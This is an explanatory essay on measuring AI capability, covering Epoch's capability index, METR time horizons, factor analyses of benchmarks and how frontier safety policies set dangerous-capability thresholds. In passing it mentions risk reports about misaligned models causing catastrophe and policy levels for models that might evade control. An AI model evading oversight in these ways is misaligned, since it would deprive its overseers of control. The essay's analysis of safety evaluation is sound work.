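The new method starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability and difficulty, and looser assumptions about slopes and noise. It then draws thousands of complete sets of values, and sets that explain the scores well come up more often. A model's ECI is its average over these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

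Epoch can compare two models by counting the draws in which one is higher, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. If two models took the same benchmarks, underestimating the difficulty of those benchmarks means underestimating both models, so their estimates rise and fall together. The gap between them can therefore be much more certain than either position. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty because their positions are fixed, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

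Epoch now gives each benchmark its own noise level, which shrinks as the predicted score approaches 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically differ from the prediction by ten percentage points when the prediction is 50%, they differ by about two when it is 99%. Epoch also tightened the entry rule. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but once it qualifies, all its scores count, including perfect ones.

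The new method describes noise with a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces perfect scores with 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this choice affects the results.

With the formula, the estimate depends on how a perfect score is entered. Suppose a model's only result is a perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and ten points of noise in the middle of its range. The most probable capability is about 21 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty if the score is entered as 99.9%, and about 17 if it is entered as 99%. Least squares did not have this problem, because predictions of 97% and 99% both leave almost no error against a perfect score.

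The effect on a real model should be smaller, since its estimated ability also depends on its other scores. But the gap between 99% and 99.9% is hard to defend as a measurement, because the highest score below 100% on a 200-question test is 99.5%. Perfect scores are most common when strong new models take old tests, so comparisons across several years seem the most affected.

### Human time as the measure of difficulty

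METR's time horizon uses nearly the same curve but gets its difficulties from people. Software engineers attempt each task under a clock, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where that isn't possible, as for 29% of the tasks, an expert supplies the value. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. In METR's original version, the log odds that an AI completes a task that takes people time t are

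α − β log₂(t),

with a separate α and β for each AI. The 50% time horizon is the t at which this equals zero. GPT-4's is about four minutes.

An ECI score has no meaning by itself, whereas "half of the tasks that take an engineer an hour" is easy to picture. But a scale based on task times requires timing people on every task, which makes it hard to combine dozens of existing benchmarks this way.

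If each AI has its own β, the ranking can depend on the chosen success rate. For example, an AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.5 ranks above one with a 50% horizon of 40 minutes and a β of 1 when the success rate is 50%. At 80%, the order reverses, because the first AI's horizon is about 9 minutes and the second's is about 15. A later version from METR uses the same β for every AI, which rules out such reversals and also predicts results on unseen tasks better.

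Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead, and in their fuller model they also estimated each task's own difficulty from the AI results.

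The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Both new models beat METR's shared-β version on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from older AIs, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the correction has little effect on the ranking of current ones.

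Their analysis also shows that running an AI ten times on one task can provide far less evidence than running it on ten separate tasks. If runs were independent, the baseline model implies that an AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%.

Their most surprising result is that the fuller model's ability estimates, once rescaled, are almost identical to METR's published horizons. They are closer to those horizons than the model's own horizons are, which it gets by converting the abilities into minutes. METR's chart may therefore show ability on this set of tasks better than it shows the length of task an AI can do.

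The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how this uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected because multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number, which doesn't change the models' order or the growth rate. An error that affected long tasks more than short ones would be worse. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for the most likely such error, which is that METR used stronger engineers on harder tasks.

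METR has since moved to harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. They also use a second measure, the MCI, which has its own statistical model. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may be different for longer tasks. If difficulty again barely rises with task length beyond 30 hours, horizons could increase sharply with little change in ability.

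### The objection to equal intervals

Over the same period, the ECI scores of the best models have risen roughly linearly, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. Yet Ho and colleagues found that one measure is close to a simple transformation of the other. It is unclear which of them shows how fast capability is really growing.

A sceptic can reply that neither does, because no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful equal intervals. For the ECI, a little algebra makes the point. Define a new scale, U, that starts at 1 for an ECI of 130 and doubles with every ten points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 1, a model at 140 gets 2 and GPT-5 gets 4. If V is a benchmark's difficulty on the new scale, the expected score becomes

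Uᵏ/(Uᵏ + Vᵏ),

where k is a constant for each benchmark (ten times its slope, divided by the natural logarithm of 2). This predicts exactly the same score as the ECI for every model on every benchmark. On the ECI, the steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 are equal. On U, the later step is twice as large. No benchmark result could ever show which scale is right, because they never disagree about a result.

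The spacing of models on the ECI comes from assuming that scores follow a logistic curve in the difference between capability and difficulty. Other S-shaped curves may fit about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. The fit also assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and slope, though it isn't obvious why chess puzzles, software repair and science questions should share the same shape. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, the scores could be used to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them.

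The choice of benchmarks makes this worse. Researchers write new tests to separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. If new benchmarks cover narrower ranges of difficulty than old ones, the fitted slopes should be steeper, but how well the fit separates that change from faster progress by the models depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This is one reason to be cautious about claims that progress accelerated in 2024, when reasoning models and tests of reasoning arrived together.

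Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero and equal intervals, so one AI's horizon can be twice another's. That doesn't necessarily mean the AI is twice as capable. If capability were proportional to the horizon, each doubling would add as much capability as all earlier progress in AI combined, and at the current rate that would happen every 3.6 months. Taking the logarithm avoids this odd conclusion, but then the unit is no longer a minute, and the choice of a logarithm has to be justified separately.

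### What still holds on any scale

U ranks the models in the same order as the ECI, as does any other scale that increases whenever the ECI does. A 99% probability that one model ranks above another also stays 99% on all of these scales.

Predicted scores also hold, because they are the same on both scales. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI. With the slopes and difficulty given above, its expected score is about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI. Such predictions can be far off for an individual model. In older data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have an ECI of 139.2 at certain settings, but they scored 74% and 58% on a mock mathematics competition. Better intervals wouldn't fix this problem, because it comes from using one number for a model's whole profile.

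Delays measured in months also stay the same when the scale changes, if they are calculated from the date when the best model first reached a given level. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1, the leading model of December 2024, a score of 142.7. A new model with that score is level with the frontier of December 2024 on the ECI, on U, or on any other rising scale. Months seem the most useful way to express a gap between two companies or countries, because most people have some idea of what two years of AI progress looks like.

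Claims about the relative size of jumps don't hold across scales. Ho and colleagues suggest using the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, and by that measure o1-mini was about half a step better than GPT-4. But their own formula converts capabilities into time horizons, and on that scale, measured in minutes, o1-mini was only about 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The ratio between Epoch's two rates of progress, 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without, would also be different on another scale with the same predictions. Straight-line forecasts depend on the scale too, since a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Even on a single scale, the data may not determine the trend's shape. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian item-response model and finds that four growth curves fit equally well.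 Horizons reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 on one curve, but could reach that length as early as July 2028 on another.

### Replies to the objection

Epoch AI makes the fairly modest claim that equal steps on its index are, in theory, equally "impressive". In *Epoch Capabilities Index*, it adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When the index launched, for example, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch thereby concedes much of the objection, though "impressive" is too vague to establish what would count as evidence for equal steps.

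A better defence is that ECI intervals have a definite meaning in terms of benchmarks. If the curve fits, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, wherever the model starts. A twenty-point gain applies that multiplier twice. So "this jump was twice that one" can mean that the log odds rose by twice as much on every benchmark, which people can check against new scores. The sceptic can accept this and still deny that doubling the change in log odds doubles the change in capability, but it isn't a mistake to read the claim as one about log odds only.

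Small steps are also safer to compare than large ones, because any smooth scale is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. On U, successive steps of ten ECI points differ by a factor of two, but successive steps of two points differ by only 15%. Comparing the gaps between this year's leading models is therefore more reasonable than comparing progress in 2026 with progress in 2023.

Someone comparing large jumps can measure a quantity that matters for their decision. An employer might use hours of work saved, and an investor might use what customers will pay for an upgrade. Both have real units, though neither measures capability in general. For a claim about AI progress as a whole, the sensible test is to repeat the calculation on the ECI, on time horizons and on the logarithm of time horizons. If the later jump is larger on all three, the claim doesn't depend on one choice of scale,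 though flaws in the same underlying tests could still affect them all.

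## How much of a model's ability does one scale capture?

A one-dimensional fit like the ECI gives every model a single number, even when the model is much better at some things than at others. To find out how much that number leaves out, researchers check whether scores on different tests are correlated across models. If one underlying ability determined every score apart from noise, a model that beat another at mathematics would nearly always beat it at coding and biology too.

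### Components and factors

Principal component analysis, which can supply the weights for an index, also measures how much of the variation in scores a single weighted sum misses. Suppose there are 12 tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance when the squared weights add up to 1. If its variance is 9.5, it accounts for 79% of the total. Each later component has the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and all 12 components together account for the total variance.

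Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor, a model's score on test j is

xⱼ = λⱼg + uⱼ,

where g is general ability, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and uⱼ is everything specific to that test, including noise. If g and the scores are standardised and the specific parts are unrelated, tests j and k have a correlation of λⱼ × λₖ. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 imply correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. If two coding tests correlate much more strongly than their loadings imply, they share something besides general ability, and the analysis needs a second factor.

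Percentages of variance from the two methods aren't directly comparable, because components account for all the variance and factors account only for the variance the tests share. To decide how many components or factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep only the components or factors that are larger than the random tables would produce.

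The first component can explain a high percentage of the variance and still score specialists unreasonably. In the invented table, the component that counts biology against D accounts for 67% of the variance.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. Epoch kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across reasoning settings. It filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models.

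The first component accounts for about half the variance. All its weights are positive and fairly even, so it works much like an average. Among the benchmarks that matter most, the weights range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for a graduate-level science test. The second component is borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the others look like noise.

The second component gives positive weights to agentic tests, such as office work (0.42) and computer use (0.37 and 0.35). It gives negative weights to video questions (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

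The second component would look like a trade-off with any data, because the first component's weights are all positive and the second must have some negative weights to be uncorrelated with it. But the method doesn't force one company's models to gather at one end. Epoch thinks Anthropic's models do so because of the company's focus on agentic coding. That seems plausible, though filling in missing scores from similar models may have made the groups look tidier than they are.

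### How many dimensions other studies find

Earlier studies also found that scores rise together, but disagreed about how many dimensions were needed to explain them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance, though the overall fit was poor, as expected with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

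*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyses the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively, and the analysis found a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The paper notes that the general factor in human intelligence tests usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that among 77 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions), the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%.

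Recent replications give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70%, but two more are larger than chance would produce. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) keeps eight factors for 60 models on 44 tasks, but it uses a wider range of tasks than most studies and a looser rule, which keeps components with a variance above 1 and aims to cover 85% of the total.

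The rule matters a great deal when the first component is large. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations with complete results on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The first component had a variance of 9.53, above the 1.79 that random data would produce. The second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only the first. But the first component left only 2.47 of the total variance for the other eleven. The second would have needed nearly two-thirds of that remainder to pass, so its failure is weak evidence that the rest is noise.

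Zhu therefore also tested whether extra factors help to predict scores, by predicting each benchmark from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, an average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. With tree-based prediction methods, the average did better than the factors, but those methods predicted the four work benchmarks less well overall. On this evidence, one number captures most of the differences between a broad set of models, and the small remainder is still useful for prediction.

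### Why scores rise together

Benchmark scores can be strongly correlated, and so produce a strong general factor, whether models have one underlying ability or many. Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, a single ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's progress on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

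The general factor also partly reflects newer models being better at most things. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in the factor. Adjusting every score for release date cut the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

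Size is another common cause. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of open models was largely a proxy for their number of parameters. Zhu reports that adjusting that leaderboard's scores for size lowered their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The general factor is still useful, because newer and larger models are more capable. But it is less useful to someone choosing between this month's two best models, who already knows that both are new and probably large.

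Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models and found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. The average had to be near −1/4 because the first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. But competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and primary-school arithmetic with coding (0.53), which suggests that models differ in more than general ability.

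### A strong factor can say little about the leaders

In Epoch AI's collection, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when benchmarks cover models with a wide range of release dates, because models released many years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

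A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each score is the model's general ability plus a part specific to the test. The specific parts have a standard deviation of 3 and are independent of general ability and of one another. If general ability has a standard deviation of G, two tests have a correlation of

r = G²/(G² + 9).

If general ability and the specific parts are also normally distributed, two randomly chosen models cross on a pair of tests with probability

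arccos(r)/π.

The table compares a broad set of models, with G = 10, and a group of leaders, with G = 2.

| | All models | Leaders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correlation between two tests | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Pairs that cross on two tests | 13% | 40% |
| Pairs that cross on at least two of ten tests | 35% | 92% |
| Variance explained by the first component of ten tests | 93% | 38% |

The specific parts are equally large in both columns. The leaders cross more often only because their general abilities are closer together. With ten tests, one model dominates the other in about 65% of pairs across all models but only 8% of pairs among the leaders. (The top of a normal distribution isn't itself normal, so the exact shares would be somewhat different for leaders picked out by their scores.)

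A first component can therefore explain 93% of the variance even if the top models often rank differently on different abilities. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores were six points apart when its general score was only two points above Fable 5.1's. Zhu recommends comparing models released around the same time, which removes most of the trend over time. This comparison is more relevant to a buyer, but it also makes a single number less informative.

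### Models with several abilities

An item-response model can include more than one ability. In the multidimensional version that *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (2026) describes, each test-taker has a list of abilities, θ₁ to θₖ. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a separate discrimination for each ability, a₁ to aₖ. The probability of success can be written

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₖθₖ − b))).

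Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, at a rate that depends on the item. If an item has discriminations of 2 and 1, one point of the first ability is worth two points of the second. Each item is in effect a weighted index, with its discriminations as the weights.

A 2026 extension of the ECI applies this method with four abilities and adds nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. People often get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can reproduce both results, because a test-taker placed higher on it is expected to score higher on every test.

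The extension's four axes, with the position in late August 2026, were:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology, chemistry and physics questions, FrontierMath | Probably above every group |
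| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software repair and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Below people, but no frontier model had taken the defining tests |

The science result partly reflects breadth of knowledge. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts 43%. Chemists specialize, but the questions cover the whole subject, so the model's higher score doesn't show that it would be better at running a laboratory. The last row may instead understate models' ability, because people's lead there is over old models.

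The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But the single scale had to fit people and AI models together, including on the puzzles where they differ most, so the comparison doesn't show how much four axes would help with data from AI models alone.

The data were also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available, about six for each test-taker. Repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes. To settle on one set, the researchers assumed that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. They also assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members, so the dominance ordering among these human groups is partly assumed in advance. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis, which makes the comparison with skilled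 generalists unreliable.

### Do the axes belong to the models?

In models with several abilities, the scores don't determine the directions of the axes. *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets* (2026) notes, for a closely related model, that rotating the abilities and loadings together leaves the probability of every answer unchanged.

Rotating the axes can change whether one model dominates another. If coding and biology in the invented table are treated as two abilities, C has 55 and 45 and D has 40 and 75, so neither dominates. After a 45-degree rotation, the first axis measures the sum of the two abilities and the second measures biology minus coding, both divided by √2. C now has 71 and −7, and D has 81 and 25, so D is ahead on both axes, although every predicted score is unchanged. Reversing the second axis is equally legitimate, and then neither model dominates.

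The four-axis extension avoids axes like "biology minus coding" by requiring every loading to be positive. A model that leads on every axis then has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But if every benchmark draws on several abilities, a model can lead on all the benchmarks and still trail on one axis. Requiring positive loadings still allows more than one solution, so the fit needed extra assumptions.

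Researchers must also decide whether to let the factors correlate. Zhu does, and two of the three pairs of factors have correlations of 0.67 and 0.72. Forcing the factors to be uncorrelated would change what they mean. A "reasoning" factor, for example, would exclude the part of reasoning ability that correlates with ability at everything else. The factors' names are also interpretations. Maimon and colleagues used language models to name each factor from the tasks with the highest loadings. They don't claim that eight is the one correct number of skills.

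The axes also depend on the benchmarks and test-takers. Krakauer tracked the direction of the first component as new models entered the data. With four benchmarks, it never turned by more than 0.57 degrees. With a fifth, on graduate-level science, adding DeepSeek V3 alone turned it by 6.4 degrees. An ability can't have an axis if no benchmark tests it or if every test-taker has it to the same degree. Abstract puzzles may stand out in the four-axis extension largely because its test-takers include people.

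A fitted axis describes a particular table of test-takers and benchmarks, but it may also reflect something real about the models. It probably does if the same axis appears with new models and different tests, and helps predict scores that weren't used in the fit. Claude models' strength in software partly meets that standard, since it has lasted through most generations.

### Separate scales for mathematics and software

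Epoch AI's mathematics and software scales avoid the rotation problem because people choose which benchmarks belong to each field. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch describes keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimating each model's capability by least squares, using only its scores in that field. A high score on the mathematics scale means that a model did well on the listed mathematics benchmarks relative to their difficulty, so the score is easier to interpret than a position on a factor.

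Epoch then rescales each field so that the general index's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep their scores from that index, which are 20 points apart. If GPT-5 had led by 24 points in mathematics and 16 in software before this step, both leads would become 20, and a point of mathematics would stand for a larger gain than a point of software. The scales therefore can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software over the years, but they can show whether one company's models have become stronger in a field relative to their general scores.

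The estimates can also rest on very little data. To calculate intervals, Epoch repeatedly resamples each model's benchmark results in the field, with replacement, and estimates its capability again. If a model has only the minimum of two results, half of these samples contain the same result twice.

The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it can reflect cybersecurity skill only through abilities that also help on other tests, such as coding. Epoch therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fitted a separate joint scale.

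### Several axes still need an ordering

Four numbers describe a model better than one, but profiles can then cross again. In the four-axis extension, the best models of August 2026 were ahead of experts in scientific knowledge but behind them on abstract puzzles, so neither dominated the other. Ranking them overall would require weights for the four abilities, which the fit doesn't supply.

Using a few broad axes instead of dozens of benchmarks makes dominance more common, but it can also cause a specialist to drop off the Pareto front. The four-axis extension puts biology questions on the same axis as FrontierMath. Suppose we do the same with the invented table, averaging mathematics and biology into a science axis, and coding and cybersecurity into a computing axis. B then has 70 for science and 55 for computing, while D has 62.5 and 37.5. B now dominates D, so D is no longer on the Pareto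 front, even though it is the best of the four models at biology.

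## Which ordering should decide whether a dangerous-capability threshold is crossed?

Model D has the lowest average of the four invented models on the equal-weight index, at 50, but it is the only one that scores above 70 in biology. If a company requires extra safeguards for any model above that score in biology, only D needs them. No cut-off on the index gives that result, because any cut-off low enough to include D would also include the other three.

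The average goes wrong because it is a compensatory rule, which lets strength in one capability offset weakness in another. D's poor coding lowers its average but doesn't make its help with biology any less dangerous. Company policies therefore set separate thresholds for each risk area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and usually require action when a model crosses any one of them. If xⱼ is a model's score in area j and tⱼ is the threshold for that area, the model needs safeguards when the largest margin xⱼ − tⱼ is above zero.

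This any-threshold rule needs no weights or common scale because it compares each score only with its own threshold. It also respects dominance, since A and B must cross any threshold that C crosses. With a cybersecurity threshold of 65, A would need safeguards against hacking and D against biological misuse, and nobody would have to decide which was more dangerous overall. An all-threshold rule, which acts only when a model crosses every threshold, would require no safeguards for either model.

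The any-threshold rule covers only the dangers on its list. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. Under a policy with that gap, A's cybersecurity score would not trigger any threshold. Anthropic's report also names eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that dealing with eight known problems is poor evidence about a ninth that nobody thought of.

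### False alarms

The more thresholds a policy has, the more often a harmless model will cross one by chance. Suppose a company uses ten independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. The probability that a harmless model triggers none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it triggers at least one about 40% of the time. That figure is lower if the indicators are correlated, because their false alarms tend to coincide.

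Stricter indicators raise fewer false alarms but miss dangerous models more often. To bring the overall false-alarm rate down to 5%, each indicator's rate has to fall to about 0.5%. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, and a dangerous model's true score on the relevant indicator is 2.5 standard errors above a harmless model's. Making the indicator stricter then lowers its chance of detecting the dangerous model from 80% to 47%.

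The company could instead wait for two alarms, which a harmless model sets off only 8.6% of the time. This rule is sensible if all ten indicators measure the same danger. But if each measures a different danger, a specialist like D will usually set off only one alarm and be missed.

A better option is to follow each alarm with a more careful test. If the follow-up wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, a harmless model gets a confirmed alarm about 5% of the time. If it also detects 90% of dangerous models, the two tests together catch 72% of them, far more than 47% for the same rate of false alarms. But careful tests take experts and time.

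The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as applying needless safeguards, the safeguards are worth applying whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. A 40% false-alarm rate may be fine when an alarm means another week of testing, but few companies would accept it if every alarm cancelled a release.

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to change the threshold, or find some other way around the rule, whenever a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He would rather they honoured the threshold even then. That seems right, because the company judging whether the model is harmless also wants to release it.

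### Projects with several stages

A single risk area can involve several capabilities. Suppose a harmful project has three stages, all of which must succeed, and that success at one stage is independent of success at the others. Two more invented models, J and K, give a user these chances:

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Average | Whole project | If the user can do stage 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
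| J | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

J has the higher average, but K is more dangerous to give to somebody who needs help with all three stages, because the chance of completing the project is the product of the three stages' success rates. For somebody who can already do the third stage, J is more than three times as dangerous as K. Anyone who succeeds at stage 3 unaided more than about 15% of the time is more likely to complete the project with J.

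So J and K have no single order of danger. A threshold has to specify whose abilities the model adds to, and many do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of helping people with "basic technical backgrounds" to create and deploy weapons. A policy limited to such people would rank K as more dangerous than J, and could miss the danger of giving J to a trained specialist.

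A company that tracks only the average also can't tell whether a model has improved at its weak stage or at a strong one. If J's chance at stage 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its average rises from 0.63 to 0.67 and its chance of completing the project doubles from 8% to 16%. If its chance at stage 1 rises from 0.9 to 1 instead, the average rises by the same amount, but the chance of completing the project only reaches 9%.

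The Frontier Model Forum describes two main ways for developers to deal with this. A bottleneck assessment tests the capabilities that experts believe are holding attackers back. If the model can't supply one of them, the developer concludes that the bottleneck would remain even if the model were widely shared. This is an all-threshold rule within one project. With a threshold of 0.4 at every stage, K crosses and J doesn't. If several routes lead to the same harm, an any-threshold rule applies across them, so a model counts as dangerous if it meets the threshold at every stage of at least one route. The assessment depends on the experts identifying the right bottlenecks, and it gives the wrong answer about J if many people can do stage 3 without the model.

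A threat simulation assessment tests a large part of the project from end to end. Novices attempt a safe imitation of it, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates. The assessment doesn't assume that stages are independent. If the same half of users succeed at every stage, K's chance for the whole project is 50% rather than 12.5%. The assessment also accounts for second attempts. If users notice their failures and can try each stage three times, the chances rise to 27% with J and 67% with K.

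But simulations are slow and noisy. With 50 novices in a group and a true success rate of 8%, we would expect only about four to succeed, so a few lucky or unlucky people could change the conclusion. These limits justify using cheaper tests to decide which models need a simulation, but not abandoning simulations altogether.

### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set thresholds by risk area. Companies revise these documents often. The table describes Anthropic's policy as of July 2026, OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

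| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Risks from misaligned models, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold | "Critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with exploratory ones for models that might evade control |
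| How results become one judgement | A written argument in a Risk Report, drawing on tests, staff surveys and trends | Automated tests with preset warning levels, then deeper expert tests; an internal safety group advises and company leaders decide | Early-warning tests with preset alert levels, then a broader assessment of whether the risk is acceptable |
| When it tests again | In periodic Risk Reports | For each new frontier model, and for smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains | For a new frontier model's first outside release, then after meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |

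None of the three companies averages its risk areas together or uses a formula to combine several results within an area. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use preset numbers as alarms, much like the two-step tests described above, but people make the final decision. They can therefore allow for a flawed test or an unusual model. However, outsiders can't easily predict what a given set of scores would lead to, or object afterwards that the company broke its own rule.

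General measures have played a bigger part in deciding when to test than in deciding whether a threshold is crossed. Earlier versions of two of the policies used effective compute, the amount of computing that would produce an equally good model with a fixed training method. Under its 2024 version, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase. Anthropic's October 2024 version required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in risk-relevant fields, or after six months' worth of further fine-tuning. The later wording on "unexpectedly large gains" or "a material rise" leaves more to judgement, but it can cover a gain in one field that barely changes a general measure.

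AI research is different because all three policies base their thresholds on general progress itself. Google DeepMind has a level for AI that accelerates progress substantially beyond its historical rate. One way to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, and in 2026 the company and its critics had to decide whether it had been crossed.

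### Anthropic's index and the AI research threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in Anthropic's policy. The first is that the company observes or expects capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the research, not from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic measures the rate of progress with the AECI, its own version of the ECI that also covers unreleased models.

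The index became important with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its best models before a chosen break and another to the scores of those after it. Whether the increase in slope crossed the threshold depended on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, just under the threshold. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, far above the threshold.

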